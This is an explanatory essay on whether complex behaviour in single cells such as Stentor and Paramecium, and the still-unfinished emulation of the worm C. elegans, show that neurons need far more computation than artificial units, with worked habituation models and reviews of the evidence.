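# What single-cell behaviour and the worm C. elegans show about the complexity of neurons and the cost of emulating brains

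## The two arguments and the terms they use

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Since the 1940s researchers have also worked with drastically simplified mathematical versions of them, and the artificial neural networks used in present-day AI are built from very large numbers of these units. Neuroscientists have long argued about how much the simplification leaves out. The answer affects estimates of how much computing it would take to run a copy of a brain, or to match one with AI. People who make these estimates usually count the neurons and the connections between them, and assume a few arithmetic operations for each signal. If a real neuron does much more than an artificial one, their totals are too low, perhaps by a lot.

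Two facts from biology keep coming up in this dispute. The first is that some single-celled organisms hunt, avoid harm and learn. A neuron is also a single cell, which raises doubt about whether it is as simple as a unit in an artificial network. The second is that nobody has yet run a faithful copy of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans* on a computer. This worm is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known since the 1980s how they connect.

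### Real and artificial neurons

An artificial neuron takes n numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the "bias", and y is the output. Many networks use an f that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, a unit might have inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.2. The sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, the sum drops to −0.4, so the output is 0.

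That took three multiplications and three additions. In general, a unit with n inputs needs about 2n FLOP per update, plus a little more to compute f. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A unit with a thousand inputs needs about 2,000 FLOP per update.

A biological neuron is more complicated. Other neurons contact it at synapses, junctions where the sender usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiver's voltage. Most synapses are on the dendrites, the branches that receive the neuron's inputs. The voltage changes spread along the dendrites and combine. If the voltage at the start of the axon, the neuron's output fibre, crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down the axon to the next set of synapses.

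The weights in the formula represent synapses, and f represents the threshold. Nothing in the formula represents the dendrites or anything that goes on inside the cell. In his review *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch traces the unit to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and finds that it has changed little since.

Neuroscientists have their own simplified model, the point neuron, which has a voltage that changes over time but leaves out the cell's shape and treats all inputs as arriving at one place. Fitch also calls the units in AI networks point neurons. The difference affects how much computation is needed, though, because the neuroscientists' point neuron must be updated at every small time step, whether or not anything happens.

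### From a swimming cell to a brain

In premises, the single-cell argument runs like this:

1. Free-living single cells behave in complex ways. They find food, escape danger and learn, all without a nervous system.
2. Behaviour like that takes a great deal of computation, which must happen inside the cell.
3. Neurons are cells with the same kind of internal machinery, and they use it for the brain's work.
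4. So estimates that assign a neuron only a few operations per incoming signal are too low.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, has made this argument for decades. His favourite example is *Paramecium*, a pond organism that swims by beating thousands of hair-like cilia. In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, Hameroff (2022) points out that it finds food and mates, and learns, without synapses. He then asks, "Are neurons really that simple?" He suggests that the hidden machinery is the microtubule, a hollow tube built from copies of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules form part of the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding inside a cell, and also run through the cilia. Hameroff proposes that each tubulin flips between states like a bit in a computer.

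From there he gets to a number by multiplication. He had already done the sum in *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001), an essay for the website KurzweilAI, and the two versions make an interesting comparison:

| Operations per second for a human brain | Hameroff's 2001 essay | Hameroff's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 10³ per second = 10¹⁸ | 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² per second = 10¹⁶ |
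| Counting tubulins | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁷ tubulins × 10⁹ per second = 10²⁷ | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ per second = 10²⁷ |

The tubulin total is the same in both years only because the number of tubulins per neuron rose a hundredfold while the switching rate fell a hundredfold. The 2022 paper gives a range of 10⁷ to 10⁹ tubulins per cell and uses the highest figure. The total counts how often a protein might change state and treats every change as a useful operation, so it does not measure how much a neuron computes.

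Hameroff does cite experiments on cultured neurons in which microtubule oscillations regulated the firing of axon branches. That would make microtubules relevant to spikes, but it wouldn't show that every flip of every tubulin counts. The 2001 figure of 10⁷ tubulins is also meant to hold for cells in general, so the same method gives a liver cell as many operations per second as a neuron. Hameroff (2012) gives a partial answer in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, arguing that microtubules in dendrites and neuronal cell bodies form short, interconnected local networks, unlike the long radial ones in other cells. Hameroff argues that this arrangement suits them to processing information, but whether they do so is still in question.

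Hameroff is better known for a theory he developed with the physicist Roger Penrose, on which consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules. His operation count does not depend on that theory. In an interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he put the figure at 10¹⁵ operations per second per neuron "without even bringing in the quantum business". He has always used the count in arguments about AI. In another interview, *Quantum Consciousness, Microtubules & the Brain*, he recalls that researchers at AI meetings who were working towards 10¹⁶ operations per second were not pleased when he told them their target was eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) further away.

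The British biologist Brian J. Ford reaches a similar conclusion without relying on microtubules in *The Secrets Of Intelligence Lie Within A Single Cell*, an essay for New Scientist. He describes amoebas that pick up sand grains and build them into symmetrical, vase-shaped shells. He also describes how the red alga *Antithamnion* repairs itself. If one cell in a filament is cut through and the broken ends are held near each other, the neighbouring cells repair the gap within 24 hours. Ford reasons that the ends would drift apart in nature, so evolution cannot have prepared the alga for this, and it must be solving a problem. If an alga or an amoeba can do such things, he asks, "how can the human neuron be so lowly?"

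Ford concludes that each neuron is more like a computer than a transistor, and that the brain "may be a trillion times more capable than we imagine". He gives no calculation for the trillion and calls the underlying idea a hunch. His evidence from neurons themselves is thin. He recorded spikes from cultured cells, processed them into sound, and sensed as he listened that each spike had its own subtle modulation. Ford (2023), *Superseding the Synaptic Network*, goes beyond a hunch and states that every neuron is far more sophisticated than the most advanced computer.

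Other biologists accept much of the starting point but stop well short of these totals. Single cells do learn, at least in simple ways. The trumpet-shaped pond organism *Stentor*, for example, stops contracting after repeated jolts, and according to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) it does so with molecular machinery like that of neurons. *Paramecium* also produces electrical spikes, as neurons do. Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, explains that a spike makes it back away when it bumps into something. Gershman and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, think that *Paramecium* may do a kind of information processing that neuroscientists usually credit to networks, but they say nobody understands how. Without a known mechanism, biologists can't count how much computation these behaviours take.

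### The worm as a yardstick

*C. elegans* is neuroscientists' favourite small animal. It is transparent, its individuals are nearly identical, and the hermaphrodite, its usual sex, has exactly 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, as listed in Kaufman's *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*. A connectome is a map like this one, showing which neurons connect to which and usually the number of synapses.

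Nobody has an emulation, which has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, whatever goes on inside the model. An emulation has to match them by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. For the worm, a program that wriggles convincingly is a simulation, but to be an emulation it would have to produce the wriggling by reproducing the worm's internal causal dynamics.

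The worm argument then goes:

1. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986.
2. Ordinary computers have more than enough power to run 302 simple neurons.
3. Nobody has produced an emulation of the worm.
4. So the neurons must be doing essential computation that the wiring does not show.

The claim about computers is largely correct. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong estimated that the emulation would need about 3 billion operations per second, assuming ten artificial units per neuron, connections between all units and a thousand updates a second. The figure should be about 18 billion FLOP per second, because 3,020 units have about 9 million connections and each connection takes two operations per update. The difference hardly matters, since the small processing cards mentioned in the same comment can perform 200 trillion or more per second.

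The lack of a worm emulation is equally well established. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) calls simulating the worm an open problem, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a whole brain from its molecules and wiring upwards.

The best-known attempt to use the worm to judge how far off brain emulation is comes from Jeff Kaufman's LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011). Kaufman looked for successful worm simulations and found three projects that had tried to simulate the whole animal, all of which, he judged, had filled gaps with guesswork. He had expected more progress, and concluded that human brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" off. When pressed in the comments, he explained that the worm had taken 25 years and might take ten more,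 that a human might require a hundred times as much discovery, and that early success might attract ten times as many people. This gives 35 × 100 / 10, or 350 years, with "very wide error bars". *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a follow-up by another writer, used the worm to assess progress again a decade later.

Kaufman's conclusion is about how hard the research is, not how many operations a neuron performs. A commenter further down the same page makes the connection to neurons, guessing that most of the difficulty lies in the complexity of individual cells and inferring that whoever emulates a worm correctly will already be close to emulating much larger brains.

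David Dalrymple, who was then starting a worm project at MIT, gave a different diagnosis in the same thread. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. Consistent with this, Zanichelli and colleagues note that the electron microscope images behind most connectomes show very little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors it has, or which ion channels (the pores that set a neuron's electrical behaviour) are in the membrane.

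If Dalrymple was right, the argument's last step fails. Simulating each worm neuron could take fairly little computation, and modellers would still be stuck because they would not know what to simulate. The failure so far is evidence that something is missing, either measurements or computation, but estimates of computing needs would rise only if it is computation.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

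Each argument can be used to support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that biological neurons are more complex than artificial ones. The strong conclusion is that matching or emulating a brain would take orders of magnitude more computation than is usually estimated.

Fitch is a good representative of the weak conclusion. He argues that neurons inherit the molecular and genetic machinery of single-celled organisms simply because they are cells of the same broad type, and that their dendrites add further processing. He estimates that each neuron is roughly equivalent to one 1990s-era neural network, and draws lessons from this for the study of cognition and its evolution. Hameroff, Ford and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers hold the strong conclusion. In *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity*, Dettmers (2015) argues that the brain's computational complexity is orders of magnitude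 greater than simple models imply. He bases this on proteins that process information while a neuron is silent and genes that the neuron switches on as it works.

Some sceptics about AI use the same facts to make a different argument. In the 2023 essay *The Atom of Intelligence*, Piekniewski starts from the control loops that keep a single cell alive, says that the worm's 300 or so neurons are still largely a mystery, and concludes that the singularity (a runaway takeoff of machine intelligence) is nowhere near. Piekniewski thinks that AI research is pursuing the wrong kind of system and that more computing power would not fix this.

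The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only with an extra premise about how much of a neuron's internal activity a model has to compute, and how often. Fitch is unsure how far the gene-regulating machinery of an adult neuron records that cell's own history. He also notes that gene expression is the slowest of the processes he describes, so anyone modelling electrical activity over milliseconds can treat it as fixed. Updating a quantity once a minute takes 1/60,000 as much computation as updating it every millisecond, however complex the underlying biology.

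## What single cells do without a nervous system

The first premise of the single-cell argument is that cells with no nervous system behave in complex ways and learn. Biologists have argued over this since the early 1900s. There is now good evidence that some single cells have several different responses to the same threat, and that they learn to ignore harmless disturbances. It is much less clear whether a single cell can learn that one event predicts another. This matters a lot for the comparison with neurons, because neuroscientists usually explain this kind of learning by changes at synapses, which free-living cells don't have.

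### How *Stentor roeseli* avoids trouble

The trumpet-shaped *Stentor roeseli* is just big enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors its narrow end to a bit of algae with mucus and beats the cilia around its wide end to draw food into its mouth. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted grains of carmine, a red dye, at these cells. A cell would first bend away. If the carmine kept coming, the cell reversed its cilia, which pushed the water away from its mouth. Next it contracted down onto its anchor, and eventually it let go and swam off.

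Jennings inferred that something inside the cell had changed, because the same irritant now produced a different response. He took care to rule out fatigue. His view conflicted with that of the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of simple organisms as automatic reactions to stimuli such as light, gravity and chemicals.

Jennings's account lost credibility in 1967, when J. H. Reynierse and G. L. Walsh failed to reproduce it. But they had not really repeated his experiment. They couldn't obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which much prefers swimming to staying in one place, and their cells swam off soon after the carmine arrived. They also made the experiment a test of conditioning, prodding the cells with a needle to signal that carmine was coming. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), who recount this history in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance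 behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, suggest that one species of *Stentor* may have seemed as good as another because behaviourists of the period put little weight on innate differences.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena then repeated the test with the right species, from a golf course pond near Manchester. Carmine rarely had any effect, and they remark that they could easily have concluded that Jennings's procedure did not work. After trying alumina, glass and sand, they settled on tiny plastic beads in water containing a little sodium azide, a toxic preservative. They released pulses of this mixture from a fine glass needle next to the cell's mouth and filmed what happened.

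Few cells went through the whole sequence, and many skipped steps or took them in a different order, so the pattern shows up only in the counts. All 44 cells that let go had contracted beforehand, and 30 of them had also bent away or altered their cilia, two milder responses that the team counted together because they often happened at the same time. There were also 44 cases in which a cell both contracted and gave one of the milder responses. The milder response came first in 40 of them, compared with the 22 expected if either order were equally likely.

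After each contraction, about half of the cells that were still attached let go. If p is the chance that a cell detaches after any one contraction, the share still attached after k contractions is (1 − p)ᵏ. The best fit to the data gave p = 1 − e^(−0.689), or about 0.50. This is what would happen if each cell tossed a fair coin after every contraction, regardless of how often it had contracted before. In one recording, two cells received the same pulse and both contracted, but only one let go.

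Dexter and colleagues regard the whole sequence as a form of decision making. The cell biologist Wallace Marshall, quoted in Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, similarly says that a single cell has several possible responses and can "choose among them in a defined order".

The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The experimenters gave each new pulse when the cell seemed to have settled, and azide may have built up around it in the meantime. Dexter and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length or the accumulated azide. A cell with a low threshold for bending, a higher one for contracting and a still higher one for leaving would go through much the same sequence as the dose rose, without remembering anything. The team also set aside no time for control observations, although the footage from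 before the first pulse suggests that the behaviours were rare without one: only 10 of 70 observations showed any of them, and nine of those were mild. Jennings was right about what the cells do, but it is less certain that they do it by remembering earlier pulses.

### Getting used to a tap

*S. coeruleus*, the species that misled Reynierse and Walsh, is a very good subject for studying habituation, a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. When something jolts an anchored cell, the cell contracts into a ball within milliseconds and then takes about a minute to stretch out again. It can't feed until then, so it benefits from ignoring harmless ripples.

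In the classic experiments, published in 1969, David Wood gave anchored cells a long series of identical taps, and fewer and fewer cells contracted. Weak taps lost their effect sooner than strong ones, and a cell that had stopped responding to weak taps still contracted at a strong one. The decline depended on the number and pattern of the taps, not on how often the cell had contracted. These results make fatigue an unlikely explanation. A tired cell should not respond to a strong tap, and weak taps, which cause fewer contractions, should tire a cell more slowly.

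Wood's curves, which were averages over many cells, declined smoothly. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023), Rajan, Makushok and colleagues built an automatic tapping device and followed cells individually. For each of 22 cells, they searched for the point in the series of taps at which the contraction rates before and after differed most. The difference was statistically significant in 20 cells, and no cell showed a second step. The group average looked smooth because cells switched at different times.

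Rajan and colleagues describe a cell with two states. In one state it usually contracts when tapped, and in the other it seldom does. Between taps, it has a fixed chance of switching from one state to the other.

Rajan and colleagues showed with simulated cells that a search for the best dividing point will sometimes find a "step" even in a gradual decline. The timing of the switches is better evidence. If the chance of switching is the same at every tap, the number of taps before the switch should follow a geometric distribution, in which the switch is less likely to happen at each tap than at the one before. The real cells fitted this distribution well, and the simulated cells with a gradual decline did not match them. The result was less clear for another 44 cells that received gentler taps. Some of those responded so rarely from the start that there was no drop to find, and the timing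 was compatible with either a sudden switch or a gradual decline.

A cell that is either responsive or unresponsive only has to store one bit. More recent data suggest that *Stentor* stores more than that. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 study from Harvard, varied both the time between taps and the time the cells had to recover. A solenoid under the dish delivered 60 taps, the cells rested, and the solenoid delivered 60 more. The taps came 1, 2 or 3 minutes apart and the rest lasted 1, 2, 3 or 5 hours. With 100 cells in each of the 12 conditions, the experiment yielded 144,000 responses. Earlier studies had used a few dozen cells, but the Harvard group found that reproducible numbers require several hundred.

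When the taps were a minute apart, a typical cell's response fell by half after about 11 taps, although some cells needed only 3 and others as many as 27. A typical cell needed about 12 taps at two-minute intervals and 13 at three-minute intervals, so the number of taps mattered more than the time that had passed. Cells that were more responsive at the outset did not habituate any faster, which fits Wood's finding that contractions do not drive the decline. Individual cells again switched abruptly when the taps came every minute, but they declined more gradually when the taps were two or three minutes apart. The two-state description may therefore hold only for fairly rapid tapping.

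The most interesting result is that cells habituated faster the second time. After an hour's rest, cells that had received a tap every minute were back to about 70 per cent of their original response. When tapped again, they needed 36 per cent fewer taps to habituate halfway. Wood had already seen faster relearning in *Stentor*, and animals show it too.

The Harvard group tested the objection that the cells had a head start in the second series because they had not fully recovered from the first. One of the reviewers of *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* had long suspected this. The group plotted how fast a cell's response was falling against how strong the response was at that moment. If incomplete recovery were the full explanation, the second series would rejoin the first series' curve partway along, so a cell with a 60 per cent chance of contracting, for example,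 would habituate at the same speed in both. The two curves differed in all 12 conditions, and the reviewer concluded that the data "clearly are not consistent with that idea".

A cell seems to keep at least two records of its past. One lowers its response and fades as it recovers, while the other makes it habituate faster next time. How far a cell had recovered was almost unrelated to how much faster it habituated again, so the two do not fade together. Recovery took longer when the taps had been further apart. After an hour's rest, the response had returned to 70 per cent of its starting level in cells tapped every minute, but only to 33 per cent in cells tapped every three minutes. If cells had a single memory that faded at a fixed rate, recovery would have been faster after the more widely spaced taps. The Harvard group thinks that a chain of leaky integrators, units that add up their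 inputs and slowly lose the total, would fit the results better.

The analysis covers only cells that stayed anchored through both series, so it leaves out any that reacted by swimming away. The advantage in relearning appeared to shrink as the rest got longer, but the group plans to make its claims about this more open-ended when it revises the paper. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) has begun to address what changes inside the cell.

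### Learning that one event predicts another

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral signal predicts something that matters to it. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at the sound of a bell that had regularly come before food. To show this in a single cell, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations. A strong stimulus may have sensitised the cell, making it respond more readily to everything for a while. Or the training may have changed the water around the cell rather than the cell itself.

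Cells can also appear to learn from a reward when they are only forming a habit unrelated to it. In a 1940 experiment, *Paramecium* cells in a narrow tube got faster at escaping by swimming downwards, as if they had learned what worked. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor* in a tube with the exit at the top, and the cells still swam downwards more and more.

Beatrice Gelber made the most systematic attempt to condition a single cell, starting when she was a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, and Gelber tested whether it would learn to approach a wire that had carried some. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of *Paramecium aurelia*, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After the training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, published with the first in 1952,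 she trained another group with the bare wire only. Those cells showed no such change, so familiarity with the wire could not explain the effect.

Gelber also found that the cells did not approach the wire in the dark. They still responded three hours later if she had spaced out the training trials, but not if she had run them close together. Spaced practice has the same advantage in bees and humans. In later work, she found that the cells retained the response for up to 12 hours.

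The psychologist Donald Jensen thought that Gelber's training had changed the water rather than the cells. Samples he took near the wire after training contained large numbers of bacteria, which could have attracted the cells even if they had learned nothing. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Jensen answered that her stirring was not enough to disperse the bacteria. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same result. But when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the cells no longer responded to the wire.

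Samuel Gershman and colleagues side with Gelber in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. They argue that stirring spread the food around and so broke the connection between wire and food. Animals, too, stop responding to a signal when food is just as common without it. They also quote a reply from a 1966 review by J. V. McConnell, who pointed out that Katz and Deterline had not checked what vigorous stirring does to *Paramecium*, and that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze after a good shaking.

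McConnell's point is fair, but the argument about broken connections is weaker. Animals stop responding after repeatedly getting food without the signal, and one stir just before a test gives a cell very little of that experience. The argument also assumes that *Paramecium* learns the way animals do, which the experiment was supposed to test. Gelber's later results are better evidence for her side. Leftover bacteria should attract cells in the dark as well as in the light, and it is hard to see why they would attract them only after widely spaced training. A clearer test would move trained cells to a fresh dish and offer them a clean wire.

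Gelber lost the argument at the time, and most later reviews of the field dismissed her work or left it out. Gershman says in The Scientist's *Can single cells learn* that the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition" to assume that single-celled organisms cannot learn.

In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) used electric shocks, so leftover food was not an issue. They paired a vibration from a loudspeaker with a shock to single cells of *Paramecium caudatum*. The shock made a cell jerk backwards and spin. The vibration alone did not do this at first, but as the pairings went on, the cells increasingly responded this way during the vibration, before the shock arrived. Control cells received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals but never together, and their responses showed no sustained increase. According to Gershman and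 colleagues, cells also did not learn when the vibrations and shocks were timed randomly relative to each other, and trained cells remembered for up to 24 hours.

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* nevertheless counts the experiment as inconclusive because it did not rule out sensitisation or pseudo-conditioning, in which the shocks alone make an animal respond to the signal. That seems too harsh, at least about pseudo-conditioning. If shocks alone had made the cells respond to the signal, the control cells should have responded too. The inconsistent results of other experiments with shock or heat are a better reason for doubt.

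The evidence for learning in other species is patchy. *Learning in a simple biological system* mentions early reports that *Tetrahymena*, another single-celled pond organism, can learn to avoid light, and a later study that failed to replicate them. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, researchers paired an electric field with a peptide that guides the movement of *Amoeba proteus*. The amoebae then moved for an average of 44 minutes in a pattern consistent with conditioning.

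The latest claim of associative learning in *S. coeruleus* comes from a 2026 preprint by Gershman's group. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the group gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, which normally produces only a modest response, then a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairs the cells were contracting at the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued. Gershman told Refractor he was surprised because there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in this organism.

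Sensitisation could produce the same rise and fall. A few strong taps might make a cell sensitive enough to contract at a weak one, and habituation would then weaken the response as the tapping continued. To exclude this, an experimenter would give other cells just as many weak and strong taps but at unrelated times, much as Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid did with vibrations and shocks. Refractor's account includes no such group, so the rise in responses to the weak tap does not show that the cells had linked the two taps.

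It is also possible that tests designed for rats and pigeons don't suit microbes well. McGivernLab's *Events* calls this question unresolved in its description of a November 2026 workshop on learning in *Stentor*, *Amoeba* and similar organisms.

### Hunting and anticipation

A cell can also do impressive things without learning. *Lacrymaria*, a single-celled predator, hunts with a long, flexible neck. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* links the coordination of its movements to the mechanics of its cytoskeleton, and makes the same link for *Euplotes*, which walks on leg-like bundles of cilia. Dexter and colleagues note that *S. roeseli* eats rotifers, tiny animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system.

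The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, so it is a poorer stand-in for a neuron than *Stentor* or *Paramecium*. It can learn to ignore unpleasant chemicals, and when two moulds fuse, a learned response can pass from one to the other. Slime moulds can also anticipate disturbances that come at regular intervals (*Learning in a simple biological system*). This requires the mould to keep time somehow, but not to link two different events.

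The table gives an evidence rating and a rough timescale for each behaviour. For learned behaviours, the timescale is how long the learning or the memory lasts.

| Behaviour | Organism | Quality of evidence | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending, reversing cilia, contracting, letting go | *Stentor roeseli* | Good for the sequence; weaker for memory, because the irritant may have built up | Minutes |
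| Habituation to taps | *Stentor coeruleus* | Strong; several studies since 1969 | Minutes to learn, hours to recover |
| Faster relearning after a rest | *Stentor coeruleus* | Good; incomplete recovery does not explain it | Hours |
| Contracting at a weak tap that comes before a strong one | *Stentor coeruleus* | Preliminary; sensitisation is a live alternative | Minutes |
| Clinging to a wire that had carried food | *Paramecium aurelia* | Disputed; leftover bacteria may explain it | Up to 12 hours |
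| Reacting to a vibration that comes before a shock | *Paramecium caudatum* | Fairly good controls, but mixed results in similar experiments | Up to 24 hours |
| Changed movement after pairing of an electric field with a peptide | *Amoeba proteus* | Suggestive | 44 minutes on average |
| Hunting with a flexible neck | *Lacrymaria* | Good for the behaviour; not a case of learning | Seconds |
| Anticipating regular disturbances | *Physarum* | Reported, but in a cell with many nuclei | Hours |

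## Whether a cell's complex behaviour implies a complex neuron

The first premise of the single-cell argument is largely sound, but the argument still needs evidence that such behaviour takes a lot of computation and that neurons use the same machinery in similar ways.

### How much computation the behaviour takes

"Complex" can mean at least three things here. The behaviour may be varied and hard to predict, the physical mechanism may have many parts, or a program that reproduces the behaviour may need many operations. Estimates of the brain's computing needs depend on the number of operations, which can be tiny even when the behaviour looks varied and the mechanism has many parts.

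Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave the classic illustration in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crossing a beach leaves a winding track that would be hard to describe, but the ant is only steering around obstacles, so most of the complexity is in the beach. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point in *Vehicles* (1984) with an imaginary cart that has two light sensors and two motors. The cart turns away from a lamp if each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and speeds toward it if the wires are crossed. Observers would probably call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, but each needs only a couple of multiplications per step.

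The same test works for habituation. Suppose a cell contains a single leaky integrator, whose total, x, rises with every tap and then drains away:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Here t counts minutes, u is the effect of a tap (zero if there is none), and a is the fraction of x that survives from one minute to the next. Let the chance of contracting be 1/(1 + x²), a formula taken from the model in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2024). If a is 0.8 and each tap adds 0.5, then x is 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.22 and 1.48 just before the first five taps, and the chance of contracting falls from 100 per cent to 80, 55, 40 and 31. Ten minutes after the fifth tap, it is back to 95 per cent.

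Updating x takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the chance of contracting takes three more operations, for a total of five per tap. The update is itself an artificial neuron of the simplest kind, a weighted sum of two inputs, one of which is the unit's own previous output. The formula for the chance of contracting adds the nonlinearity, which is essential because Smart and colleagues show that a purely linear system cannot habituate. Habituation requires little else. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, a later review by Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), describes a circuit made of resistors, a capacitor and a diode that also habituates.

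*Stentor* does something that this model cannot do. It habituates faster the second time, and *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* found that incomplete recovery does not explain the difference. A single integrator relearns faster only if some of x is left over from the first series. Once x has drained away, the cell is back where it started. The Harvard group behind the study therefore proposes a second memory, which fills up from the first and changes how it behaves. A simple version is:

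x(t + 1) = 0.8·x(t) + (1 + z(t))·u(t)

z(t + 1) = 0.99·z(t) + 0.1·x(t)

The new quantity z decays by only 1 per cent a minute, and while it lasts it increases the effect of each tap. The table shows the chance of contracting in two series of five taps, the second starting 30 minutes after the first ends. The numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data from real cells.

| Tap | One integrator, either series | Two integrators, first series | Two integrators, second series |
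|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 49% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 13% |
| 5 | 31% | 29% | 9% |

With two integrators, the response recovers fully by the start of the second series, but it halves by the second tap instead of the fourth. This takes ten operations per tap, or one every six seconds at one tap a minute.

Linking integrators also explains the odd finding that *Stentor* recovers more slowly when the taps have been further apart. The psychologist John Staddon worked out how in the 1990s. In his model, the response of a fast integrator is the input to a slow one. Rapid taps keep the fast integrator full, so very little gets through to the slow one. Widely spaced taps give the fast integrator time to empty, so more gets through to the slow one, which then takes a long time to drain.

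Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, modelled the same idea with realistic chemistry. In their main network, a stimulus activates both a response protein and a memory protein, and the memory protein shuts the response down. The response then acts as the stimulus for a second copy of this circuit. Neuroscientists recognise habituation in animals by ten hallmarks, seven of which involve only one kind of stimulus. This network shows all seven with six proteins and 14 parameters. Computing one time step would take perhaps 50 operations, and since the chemistry is slow, one step per second should be plenty.

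In *How Cells Habituate*, Harvard Medical School's announcement of the work, Pesheva quotes the senior author, Jeremy Gunawardena, who asks, "How do cells without brains manage something so complex?" His model suggests that a rather small network could be enough. Rajan and Marshall (2024) point out in *Cellular cognition* that the model uses hypothetical proteins and does not cover the hallmarks involving a second stimulus, such as the return of a response after a different kind of disturbance. Smart and colleagues can reproduce that return by adding a single term to the equation for x.

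Simple behaviour is an equally poor guide to how complex the mechanism is. Smart and colleagues describe an experiment in which flashes of darkness made fruit flies jump, but less often as the flashes continued. A model with one fading memory and three parameters captured much of the pattern in 1,050 responses from each fly, even though a fruit fly has well over 100,000 neurons.

### Walking, swimming and growing

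Habituation is an easy case, since the cell only has to do less of something. Walking looks harder. Larson, Garbus and colleagues filmed 13 *Euplotes* cells at 33 frames per second as they walked in a straight line on their 14 leg-like bundles of cilia, and recorded which legs were moving in each frame (*A unicellular walker controlled by a microtubule-based finite-state machine*, 2022). Fourteen legs that can each move or stay still allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, patterns, but 32 "gait states" were enough to describe the patterns that occurred. The cells made only 322 of the 1,024 possible transitions among these states, and made 149 of those 322 just once.

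A program could produce a similar gait from a table of transition probabilities. Picking the next state would take a few dozen operations per frame, or one or two thousand per second. The real table would need to be larger, because the next step seems to depend partly on earlier ones. The program would also leave out the mechanics of pushing a cell along a surface, which the cell doesn't have to compute. Bundles of microtubules link the legs, and the gait lost coordination when Larson and colleagues interfered with them. So microtubules matter to this behaviour, but apparently as mechanical linkages rather than as Hameroff's bits.

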